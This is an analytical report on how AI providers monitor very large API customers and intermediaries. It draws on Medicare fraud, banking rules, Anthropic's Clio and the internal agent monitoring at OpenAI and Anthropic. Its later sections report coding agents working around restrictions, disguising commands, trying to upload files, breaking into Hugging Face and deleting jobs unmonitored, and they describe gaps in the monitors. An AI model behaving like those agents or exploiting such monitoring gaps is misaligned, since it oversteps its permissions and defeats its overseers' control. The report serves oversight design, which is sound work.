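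It's also unclear who found the fraud. The Justice Department credits its data analysts and their partners, while CMS lists calls from patients among the early warnings. CMS has a central system for scoring providers, but it reports most of the savings from the catheter case under expulsions that it didn't link to that system. Its regional contractors also run their own models, and one of those may have detected the fraud. We therefore can't tell from this case how well a growth monitor would have worked without outside complaints.

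Suspending payments gave CMS time to investigate without losing much money. An AI provider can't do quite the same, because by the time it becomes suspicious, it has usually delivered the model's answers and the agent has acted on them. It can pause new sessions or restrict what an agent may do, but an innocent customer loses the blocked work immediately, whereas an innocent medical supplier would eventually receive its money.

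### Growth compared with size

The catheter figures show why growth can be a better signal than size. CMS's *Mitigating the Impact of Significant, Anomalous, and Highly Suspect Billing Activity* (2024) compares 2022 and 2023 claims by product billing code. Claims for catheters with insertion supplies rose by more than 5,000%, and claims for curved-tip catheters by 163%. CMS found no legitimate explanation for either increase. It didn't consider a 16% rise in claims for a third type suspicious.

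Even after these increases, the two suspicious codes made up just under 1% of spending in traditional Medicare. Someone looking only for the largest items might have missed them, but an increase of more than fiftyfold in one product was easy to notice. Growth is also better than size for identifying the suppliers. They were existing companies with billing rights, and according to GAO, they suddenly billed for extreme volumes. A ranking by size would have identified them only after they had submitted many false claims, and would have listed large legitimate suppliers alongside them.

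A similar pattern appeared in 2025. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, found that spending on curved-tip catheters had passed its 2023 level. Three billers that started billing heavily in April accounted for almost 95% of that spending by September. Milliman considered the increase unusual but hadn't established that it was fraudulent.

Growth in billing is a poor test for fraud when investigators accept the wrong explanation for it. In 2024, some medical groups told CMS that billing for skin substitutes, products used to treat wounds, also looked suspicious. CMS attributed the increase to regional differences in coverage rules and to new products. CGS Medicare, a contractor that processes claims, later attributed a dramatic rise in spending on these products largely to abusive pricing. CMS had been deciding which products to remove from medical groups' financial results, and it set a deliberately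 high standard because a mistake could have cost some groups money. Its explanation was good enough for that decision, but it shouldn't have reassured a fraud investigator.

AI providers have to allow for much faster legitimate growth. But even the ninefold yearly increase in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is only about 4% a week, so a customer whose traffic doubled in a week would still stand out. A provider could also compare each customer with similar ones, as CMS does with medical specialties and regions, so that a popular new model doesn't trigger alerts for every customer who adopts it.

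An account's total traffic is a poor guide to misuse within a very large customer. If a customer ran 10 million sessions a week, a thief who added 10,000 would raise its traffic by only 0.1%. Medicare's total spending was a similarly poor guide to fraud, and CMS found the fraud by looking at individual products and suppliers. An AI provider could track each of the customer's API keys, the credentials its programs use to reach the model. If the customer divided its traffic evenly among 1,000 keys and the thief used one of them, that key's traffic would double.

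Abusers can defeat this by increasing their traffic slowly, and a new account has no history to compare against. The catheter organisation avoided looking new by buying established companies. *The Nation's Challenge to Combat Durable Medical Equipment Fraud in Medicare* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), reports that the organisation bought more than 30 and didn't tell CMS about the new owners. The inspector general recommends closer checks on suppliers that are new, have changed owners, or change the bank account where Medicare pays them. An AI provider could similarly review a sample of sessions whenever an established customer changes its owner, administrators or payment details, before its traffic grows.

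## How Anthropic samples and summarises its own traffic

Billing data can show that a customer's activity has changed, but the provider still has to find out what the customer is doing. Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use its models without staff reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in enough detail to work out how it would handle traffic that comes mostly from a few customers. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the post that announced it (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

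### From conversations to groups

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Anthropic either samples conversations directly, so that short and long ones are equally likely to be chosen, or samples individual responses and keeps the conversations they came from. The second method favours long conversations because they contain more responses.

Claude then answers a few fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants and which language they are using. It answers open questions with a summary of one or two sentences that leaves out names and other private details.

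A small separate model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an algorithm called k-means can group them. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To name a group, Claude reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 similar ones from outside, then describes what distinguishes the group. Claude also arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

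When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system deletes any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Anthropic's definition of private information covers both people and small organisations, such as a business with 15 employees.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens. At that rate, the invented provider could summarise all 100 million of its weekly sessions for about $49,000. But agents' sessions can be far longer, and if the average were 100,000 tokens, the cost would be about $2.5 million a week.

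### The accuracy and privacy tests

For the main accuracy test in 2024, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations and matched the groups to the topics, placing 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Staff also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

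The test had nearly a thousand conversations per topic on average, so it doesn't show how well Clio finds a topic with only ten conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says that the published accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. A provider looking for agents that exceed their instructions would have to ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour, and the 2024 researchers did not validate questions of that kind.

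To test privacy, the researchers had a model look for private information at each stage of processing 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. In 2026, Anthropic also had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from groups that Anthropic had produced for outside researchers. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project that many unrelated people used.

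### Which customers the system covers

Most of Anthropic's published research with Clio leaves out its business customers:

| Use | Traffic included | Traffic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Research results, 2024 | Free and Pro users of the chat product | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Safety investigations, 2024 | Free and Pro users, and some traffic on Anthropic's own API | Certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention |
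| Outside researchers' studies, 2026 | Free, Pro and Max users | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Economic Index data on the API | A sample of traffic on Anthropic's own API | Customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud |

Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the outside studies. Each team studied roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the group descriptions and counts, Anthropic (2026) explains in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. A study of how scientists use Claude, released in November 2026, also used consumer accounts, with 207,049 sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

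In safety investigations, Clio also keeps groups that come from only a few accounts, skips the final privacy check and lets staff trace a group back to the accounts behind it. Anthropic restricts these results to a small number of authorised employees. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that research use never analyses a specific customer's behaviour. Overseeing a very large customer requires that kind of analysis, so only the safety version could be used for it. Tamkin and colleagues don't explain how Anthropic chooses which API traffic to include in safety runs, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover its largest customers.

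### What the Economic Index found about the API

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude, applies similar methods to API traffic. In the first report to cover the API, published in September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use there as automated, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat product.

Automated use here means that Claude completes a task with little input from the user. Someone who pastes a letter into the chat window and asks for a translation counts as automating, so the 77% is not the share of traffic that software sends.

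The next edition, Anthropic (2026), used data from November 2025 and found that the automated share on Claude.ai had fallen to 45%, while automation still dominated on the API. The ten most common tasks made up 32% of API records, up from 28% in August. The equivalent share of Claude.ai conversations was 24%. One in ten API records involved fixing software errors.

For the edition published in March 2026, Anthropic sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai and its own API, according to The Decoder (2026). The sample covered about a week in February. Anthropic (2026) reported slightly more collaborative use on both platforms, so the automated share had probably fallen slightly.

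The newest edition came out in June. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations every day instead of drawing on a single week. It also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, an agent product for general work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. This makes a reviewer's job harder because an agent's session may contain very little from the person whose wishes the agent is supposed to follow.

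Anthropic's *Data Documentation* shows that the API figures count records and combine all customers. If a record is a single request, an agent that makes 50 requests to finish one task would add 50 records. Anthropic interpreted the rise in the top ten tasks' share as a sign that the most valuable uses were producing outsized economic value. But a few large customers expanding their existing work would also raise that share, and readers can't distinguish the two explanations using the published totals.

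The index may also leave out much of the business traffic that comes through cloud marketplaces. PPC Land notes that Anthropic's own API is separate from the services through which Amazon and Google offer Claude.

### Sampling by session or by customer

Suppose the invented provider summarises 100,000 sessions a week. It could draw them at random from all sessions, or choose 100,000 customers at random and take one session from each.

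| | Drawn by session | Drawn by customer |
|---|---|---|
| Giants' sessions | 50,000 | 0.5 on average |
| Middling customers' sessions | 40,000 | 100 |
| Small customers' sessions | 10,000 | 99,900 |
| Sessions that break the rules | 0.145% | 1.0% |

Half of the sample drawn by session comes from five customers. If one of them uses the model only to check product listings, that task makes up 10% of the sample. If that customer then doubles its traffic, the task's share rises to 18%, even though no other customer has changed what it does. A reader might wrongly conclude that checking listings was becoming popular.

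Sampling individual responses, as Anthropic sometimes does, would skew the sample further toward the giants. If the giants' sessions contained 50 responses each and everyone else's contained five, the giants would supply about 91% of the sample.

Sampling by customer has the opposite problem. It gives the provider a good picture of its small customers, but they send only a tenth of the sessions. There is a 59% chance that the sample contains no giant, and then the provider learns nothing about the half of its traffic that giants send.

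Sampling by session instead of by customer can greatly change a headline figure. Suppose 95% of the largest customers' sessions are automated, along with 70% of the mid-sized customers' and 25% of the small ones'. The provider would report 78% automation if it sampled by session and 25% if it sampled by customer. Both figures would be correct, but 78% describes the average session, which is relevant to the workload of the provider's monitoring systems, and 25% describes the average customer.

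Anthropic sampled sessions by person for a survey in its June edition. It linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude, taking up to 20 random sessions from each person and excluding anyone with fewer than five. The cap stops heavy users from dominating the results, which makes sense for a study of what people think about their work. It wouldn't work for overseeing a very large customer, because a problem in 1% of that customer's sessions would not appear in a random sample of 20 about 82% of the time.

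### When one customer is the whole group

The minimum number of accounts hides behaviour confined to a few accounts, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Suppose one very large customer's agents start collecting strangers' home addresses in 5% of their sessions, or 500,000 a week. About 500 of these sessions would appear in the provider's sample of 100,000, easily enough to form a group. If the rule requires 50 accounts, the system deletes the group because all 500 sessions come from one account, but it would keep the group if they came from 500 small customers.

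After the Imperial College test, Anthropic said it would raise its minimum number of users substantially in future studies. A higher minimum protects privacy, but for the invented provider, any minimum above five would hide a pattern found only among the five giants, even if all of them shared it. A minimum above 1,005 would hide anything confined to the giants and middling customers, who together send 90% of the traffic. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to meet its minimums, so one customer's unusual activity could be grouped with other people's work under a vaguer label.

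Deleting these groups is deliberate in research, because a description drawn from a single company's sessions could reveal an unannounced product, one of the harms Anthropic lists in its privacy rules. The provider should therefore apply the minimum to anything it publishes or shares widely, and run a separate oversight analysis without it.

The provider could run that analysis on one giant customer at a time. Summarising 100,000 of the customer's sessions would cost about $49 if they were short, or $2,500 if they averaged 100,000 tokens. A problem in one session in a thousand would appear about 100 times, which is the average group size that Tamkin and colleagues assumed when they estimated costs. The provider could also show the group descriptions to the customer. The customer may know whether it authorised the work, and might recognise a group of sessions that its own staff didn't create.

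### Patterns across sessions, and their limits

Clio has found misuse that single-session screening missed. In September 2024, it grouped requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Clio can also group requests that mean the same thing but use different words, which a text-matching tool would miss.

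Grouping conversations can also expose weaknesses in the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 chat conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged it. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged harmless advice on job applications and failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. In one group of unrestricted role-play, they flagged only 31% of conversations. The researchers treated Claude's scores as correct, so they would have missed any mistake that Claude and the classifiers shared.

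Rare events are a more serious problem. The average giant has 1,000 violations among ten million sessions, so a sample of 100,000 sessions from the provider's whole traffic would contain about one of that giant's violations, too few to form a group. A sample of 100,000 from that giant alone would contain only about ten. Summarising every session would capture all the violations, but at 100 sessions per group, the provider would have a million groups to review. Anthropic keeps its own number of groups secret because abusers could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

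Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't reliably determine what a user intends or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. It also analyses only the conversation, so it can't show whether anyone used the answer to cause harm.

Group size is also not a good measure of how common a violation is. Running the system twice on the same conversations produces different groups, and about a tenth of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics but go into only one group. Group names can also make behaviour sound worse than it was, partly because Anthropic's instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harm. If researchers ask Claude to find a fault in every conversation, it will find one, however minor, so Anthropic advises them to allow an answer such as "nothing notable".

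For these reasons, Anthropic treats a suspicious group as a lead to investigate, and in 2024 it took no automatic action against accounts on that basis alone. The invented provider could do the same by having reviewers read five sessions from each of the 200 most worrying groups every week, which would use 1,000 of its 10,000 reviews.

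## Coding tools and model routers that carry many users through one account

Some of the largest accounts belong to intermediaries, such as the coding tools Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Microsoft reported in July 2025 that 20 million people had used GitHub Copilot at some point, and all the users of a tool like that can look like one customer to the AI provider behind it. Routers such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway give software developers one connection to many companies' models, and those developers often have users of their own.

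The provider may know very little about the people using its models through these tools. In 2026, the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models because it couldn't immediately verify anyone's identity, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The company's revised policy allows identity checks on consumers but doesn't apply to Team, Enterprise or API customers. A tool that connects through the API can therefore bring in people whom Anthropic has never checked.

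### One violation rate for half a million users

Suppose one of the hypothetical provider's largest customers is a coding tool with 500,000 users, each running 20 sessions a week. Its violation rate is 0.01%, so 1,000 of its ten million weekly sessions break the rules. Those violations could come from 1,000 users who each broke the rules once, or from 50 users who broke them in all 20 of their sessions.

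| | 1,000 occasional offenders | 50 constant offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate of the account | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Share of users who break the rules | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Violation rate among those users | 5% | 100% |
| Sensible response | Look for a fault in the tool | Block the users |

A thousand isolated violations may well come from the tool itself, for example from a standard instruction that occasionally leads its agents to overstep. Blocking the users wouldn't fix that. If the violations came from 50 determined abusers instead, correcting the instruction wouldn't stop them.

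The tool's users may also behave more like the provider's small customers. If 1% of their sessions broke the rules, this one account would have 100,000 violations a week, as many as all the small customers together. The provider would probably find out quickly, because the allocation that best estimates total violations gives each giant about 360 random reviews a week, and reviewers would find three or four violations on average. But they couldn't tell whether those violations came from the same person.

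### A code for each user

Both Anthropic and OpenAI let an intermediary label each request with the user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a safety identifier of up to 128 characters, which the intermediary usually makes by hashing an email address or internal account number. Hashing always turns the same text into the same hard-to-reverse code, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without receiving a name. OpenAI recommends the identifier but doesn't require it.

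When OpenAI suspects a user, it may hold back the response while it runs more checks, and the user receives nothing if the checks fail. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. Everyone else on the account can keep working. OpenAI may currently restrict users in this way for suspicious biological or chemical activity, so the system may do little about fraud or spam.

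Without identifiers, OpenAI has to act against the whole organisation. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. An organisation that uses identifiers can still lose access for repeated violations.

Identifiers also make alerts much more useful when a few people commit most of the violations. If the classifiers catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 0.1% of clean sessions, as in the payments comparison, the coding tool produces about 10,900 alerts a week, of which only 8% are real. But innocent users rarely get repeated false alarms. Among 500,000 users with 20 sessions each, fewer than one innocent user a week would have three or more alerts, while all 50 constant offenders would. Nearly everyone on a list of users with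 at least three alerts would therefore be a real offender.

That list would be far less accurate if some users' legitimate work resembled abuse. If 200 security testers set off the classifier in every session, they would outnumber the offenders on the list four to one. The list also would not help identify the thousand occasional offenders, because a single real alert looks just like a single false one.

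Anthropic also accepts a hashed user ID, and its *API Safeguards Tools* describes sending one as optional. In October 2026, the company added a fuller system called user profiles for companies that run platforms or resell access. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) explain that a safety action can then apply to one end customer instead of the whole organisation. These companies can look up which of their users Anthropic has restricted or banned and request automatic messages when a ban starts or ends.

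A profile can include the user's country, account status and sign-up date, along with hashes of their name and email address. It can represent an individual or, according to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, a company to which the platform resells Claude. Anthropic's *User Profiles* warns that Anthropic doesn't verify these details. But a platform can send its customer a link to Anthropic's verification portal, and the profile shows the status of any special access the customer has, such as for cybersecurity work. Anthropic can therefore check the riskiest users itself and leave the rest to the platform.

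| | OpenAI safety identifier | Anthropic user ID | Anthropic user profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Hashed or otherwise anonymous code | Hashed code | Code linked to details about the user |
| Required? | No, but recommended | No | Every detail about the user is optional |
| Use after a violation | OpenAI can delay or block that user | Anthropic can pinpoint the violation more precisely | Anthropic can restrict or ban that user |

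### What the codes can't do

The provider depends on each intermediary to create user identifiers correctly. If a tool created a new identifier for every request, the provider couldn't connect a user's sessions. If it sent the same identifier for everyone, blocking that identifier would shut out all the tool's users. The provider could catch both mistakes by counting the sessions under each identifier.

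OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. If a tool's staff believe that OpenAI has blocked someone by mistake, the obvious fix is to give that person a new identifier, which would also let a real abuser back in. OpenAI asks intermediaries to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but it has to trust them to try.

A blocked user can also move to another coding tool, where a different identifying code hides the connection. Anthropic might spot the move if both platforms hashed the same email address in the same way, but the user could avoid that by using a second address.

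A thief with a stolen API key could leave out the user identifier or invent new ones, and the provider would then have no single user to block. If a customer normally labels every request, an unlabelled one would at least be a warning sign. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company says it lost its whole API account and suspects that someone misused one of its keys. It says it used the API only for a chat, a search and a recommendation demo on its website. This is one side of a dispute, and the company hadn't established that anyone stole a key.

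For agents, the intermediary's technical choices also affect what the provider can monitor. OpenAI runs a separate system that checks whether agents are following their users' instructions. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it covers models differently depending on how the customer connects:

| Type of connection | Does OpenAI monitor the agent? | Can it stop the conversation automatically? |
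|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a supported way of preserving the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without one | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

Two coding tools with similar users could therefore get very different oversight. When a provider divides its reviews, it should give more close review to a very large customer that connects through Chat Completions, to make up for the missing monitor.

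OpenAI's alerts go to the customer's project, so an intermediary has to match each alert to a request and then to the user whose agent made it. The agent may already have acted by then, because the monitoring runs while the agent works. For customers with zero data retention, the alert may not include a reason.

### What providers ask of intermediaries

Anthropic requires its API customers to follow its terms and usage policy and may suspend or end their access if they don't. Its advice on how to comply is mostly optional. It suggests that customers keep an ID with each request, consider requiring users to sign up, and warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. For a more thorough system, it suggests having people review prompts flagged by an automated check. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls committed partners "a second line of defense" because the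 company's own safety features can fail.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* similarly recommends that users generally have to log in. Asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. OpenAI also recommends testing the product with hostile inputs and giving users a way to report problems to a person. An intermediary could follow very little of this advice and still keep its account, as long as OpenAI didn't notice its users causing trouble.

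Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how an intermediary can help providers tell users apart. When a developer labels a request with a code for the user, Vercel forwards the code to whichever provider answers the request, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, even if Vercel switches the request to another provider's model. Vercel says this lets providers act against one user instead of all of a development team's traffic.

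Vercel relies on the developer to choose a suitable user code. It accepts up to 64 characters, half of OpenAI's limit, and in one request format it cuts off longer codes. If a developer starts every code with the same long company name, the cut could remove the part that distinguishes users, and a block on one user might affect many. For embeddings, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, Vercel sends user codes only to OpenAI's models.

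The largest intermediaries often negotiate individual contracts with providers. OpenAI says it typically uses these with large partners to make sure they follow its terms and the integration is safe at scale. In August 2026, after SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the tool. It said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, so safety may not have been the only consideration.

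OpenAI proposed to end access on November 12, giving 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed. It later extended access without announcing a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

### How banks rely on other banks

Banks have a similar problem with correspondent banking, in which one bank (the correspondent) makes payments for another (the respondent), often in a currency or country the respondent can't reach itself. The payments come from the respondent's customers, whom the correspondent may know nothing about.

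The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, covers these relationships in its Recommendation 13. Before opening an account, the correspondent must learn about the respondent's business, reputation and supervision, and assess its controls against money laundering. Senior managers must approve the account, and both banks must understand who is responsible for what. The correspondent must also monitor the payments and ask the respondent about any that look unusual, but FATF's 2016 guidance on correspondent banking clarifies that it doesn't have to check each of the respondent's customers.

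When a respondent bank's customers can use its correspondent account directly, FATF also expects the correspondent bank to satisfy itself that the respondent has checked those customers and can provide information about them on request. A coding tool's arrangement with an AI provider is similar, since its users send instructions to the model through the tool's account.

A separate FATF rule, Recommendation 17, applies when a bank relies on another firm to identify its customers. The bank must obtain the essential information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. It must also satisfy itself that the other firm is supervised and has proper controls. Even then, the bank remains responsible for the checks.

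An AI provider following the same principles could leave most identity checks to a coding tool's operator, but it would keep screening the traffic and expect the operator to answer promptly about suspicious users. It couldn't fully meet the supervision condition, because no equivalent of a bank supervisor inspects how coding tools' operators check their users. It would also have to ask whether the intermediary serves other intermediaries, as FATF's guidance expects of correspondent banks, because a router's operator may know the developer who built an application but not the people who use it.

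The HSBC case shows how badly reliance can go wrong, even within one company. In a 2012 settlement, the US Department of Justice found that HSBC's American bank had given Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. Even if all of that money had been in those transfers, it would have made up only 0.13% of their value. The case shows that a low violation rate in a very large account can hide serious harm, though a single case can't show how often reliance fails.

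### Whether large known customers need less review

There's a reasonable argument for reviewing a large, established customer less closely than its traffic would suggest. The provider knows who the customer is and has a contract with it. The customer has its own security staff and a reason to prevent misuse, since it could lose access to a model its business depends on. An intermediary can also see things that the provider can't, such as users' payment details and, in a router's case, the requests users send to rival companies' models.

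The Cursor case supports part of this argument, since OpenAI knew who had bought the tool and had a contract it could end. But the case also shows that OpenAI didn't consider a contract enough when it distrusted the owner. We can't tell from the case or the contract how often Cursor's users broke the rules. The best evidence would be random reviews that compared how often intermediaries' users and the provider's direct customers break them. If the rates were similar, an intermediary's good reputation would be no reason to review its users less.

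The auditors' risk formula gives a rough idea of how much of the provider's review a customer's own checks could replace. Without counting those checks, the provider needed 139,000 clean reviews to show that a giant had no more than 100 violations a week. If the customer's checks would miss a serious problem half the time, the number of reviews needed falls to about 69,000. If they would miss it only a quarter of the time, the number falls to zero.

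A provider should be cautious about that last result, because the formula assumes that the two sets of checks fail independently. OpenAI encourages intermediaries to use its free moderation tool, and Anthropic offers them additional safety filters. If an intermediary relies on its provider's filters, the intermediary and the provider may well miss the same abuse.

Stolen credentials also weaken the argument, because a thief benefits from the customer's good reputation without being bound by its contract. Better key security can reduce this risk. Since November 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers have been able to list the internet addresses from which their software may connect, and covered services refuse requests from anywhere else. This makes a leaked key harder to use, but it doesn't stop someone who has broken into the customer's own network. A provider could reasonably give more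 credit to a customer that restricts its keys than to one that merely has a large security department.

A mistake by an intermediary can also affect all its users at once. If the coding tool changed its standard instructions and its agents began to overstep in 0.1% of sessions, violations would rise from 1,000 to about 10,000 a week. This could happen even if every user were honest and identified. The provider could review extra sessions after each major update, when such a fault is most likely to appear, and return to a lower rate if it found nothing.

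To measure an intermediary's checks, the provider could open test accounts with it and send requests that should lead to a warning or a ban. The two companies would have to agree on this in advance, and the provider would have to keep its own filters from stopping the tests first. If the intermediary failed to act on 50 of 100 test accounts, its true miss rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. A cautious provider would assume 60% and would then need about 88,000 reviews, which would take up its entire review budget for nearly nine weeks on one customer.

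## How OpenAI reviews the work of its own coding agents

AI companies also run their own agents to write code and do research, and they can read everything those agents do. In effect, a company's own staff are one very large automated customer with no privacy barrier. OpenAI tries to review nearly all of its agents' coding work, which gives an idea of what a provider could catch, and what it would still miss, if it read almost every session from a customer that large.

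In 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read whole sessions, including what the agent saw, what it did and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works). The system sent the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups that OpenAI hadn't yet connected.

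The monitor found agents that worked around restrictions, disguised their commands or tried to upload files to the public internet. In another case, an automatic process had sent a model hundreds of requests for the time, and the model began replying with instructions to delete files. OpenAI found no deliberate sabotage and thought the agents were mostly too eager to finish their tasks.

A model might overlook misconduct by copies of itself. OpenAI has several monitors, including older models, read each session, which helps as long as they don't all miss the same things. The company also reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees noticed independently. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases.

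### From every action to fifty sessions a week

Anthropic has published more detail about how it gets from automatic reading to human decisions. In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic describes two monitors for its internal traffic. An output monitor reads what the model writes, without the request. For the agent tools that staff use most, it reads every output that includes extended reasoning. A context monitor reads the request as well, but covers only part of the traffic:

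| Internal traffic | Share the context monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Actions by agents in the most common tools | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an extra sample | 0.02% |
| Anything the output monitor flagged | 100% |

Reading 25% of actions covers much more than a quarter of the work, because the monitor also sees what led up to each action. If an agent takes ten actions and Anthropic samples each independently, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one, compared with 2% at a sampling rate of 0.2%. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, lists the same sampling rates. It adds that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

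The context monitor flags about 1% of the items it reads. Another automatic stage discards 95% of those flags, leaving about one in 2,000 of the original items. A model then summarises the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week.

Review can filter out real problems before a researcher sees them. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted many computing jobs. The monitors flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later stage focused on more dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tested that stage by adding five staged transcripts to a day's traffic, four got through. With only five transcripts, the true share that gets through could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

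GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish how many staged attacks reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. It also asks for the share of traffic monitored in each kind of deployment, since the overall share can be high even when one kind is monitored much less.

### Work the monitors never saw

OpenAI had a gap in its monitoring in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was already monitoring many training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal coding agent use, but wasn't running those monitors on the tests. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may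 be optimistic, because its investigators had improved the monitors with hindsight.

People had also missed a chance to act. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise what was going on. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

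Anthropic had a similar gap. It generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. In August it extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, but according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the monitoring still did not cover some employees and some work on sensitive computers. One employee's agent had started helper agents that nobody was monitoring. One of these helpers deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone.

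The same commentary describes a much larger gap at Anthropic. For eleven months, about 50,000 outside workers who gave feedback on the company's models used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges took place in that time. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

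A provider could look for gaps like these by comparing the number of sessions its monitors read with the number in its billing records. If it counted only the sessions that reached the monitors, its coverage would always look complete.

Stored transcripts also let a company search again after it learns what to look for. Anthropic's first search of its test runs found three break-ins, but a fourth turned up in August among transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

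Even a search on that scale can miss incidents if the model reading the transcripts makes mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents it already knew about, and they missed the one the company considered most concerning because the agent's written reasoning led them to classify its work as a simulation.

### What it would cost to read one giant's sessions

Suppose the invented provider had a model read all ten million of one giant's weekly sessions. Anthropic's charges for cached text imply input prices of $2 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $8 for the more capable Fable 5.2. Assume that a session averages 100,000 tokens, that the reviewing model reads it once and writes 1,000 tokens about it, and that output costs five times as much as input. Reviewing a session would cost $0.21 with Sonnet and $0.84 with Fable.

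Suppose also that Sonnet flags 1% of sessions and Fable discards 95% of those, similar to the rates at Anthropic, and that a person takes 15 minutes to review each remaining session at $100 an hour:

| Stage | Sessions per week | Cost per session | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads everything | 10 million | $0.21 | $2,100,000 |
| Fable rereads what Sonnet flagged | 100,000 | $0.84 | $84,000 |
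| People read what remains | 5,000 | $25 | $125,000 |
| Total | | | $2,309,000 |

Over 90% of the money goes to the first reading. If the giant spent about $35 million a week, the average for Anthropic's five largest customers, the whole process would cost about 7% of its bill. Having Fable read everything would raise that to roughly a quarter. These figures use list prices, but the provider would pay only its own computing costs, which should be lower.

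If Sonnet caught 90% of the giant's 1,000 weekly violations and Fable passed on four-fifths of those, people would see 720 violations, or about one in every seven sessions they read. Each would cost about $3,200 to find. If people read random sessions instead, they would have to read 10,000 to find one violation, which would cost $250,000.

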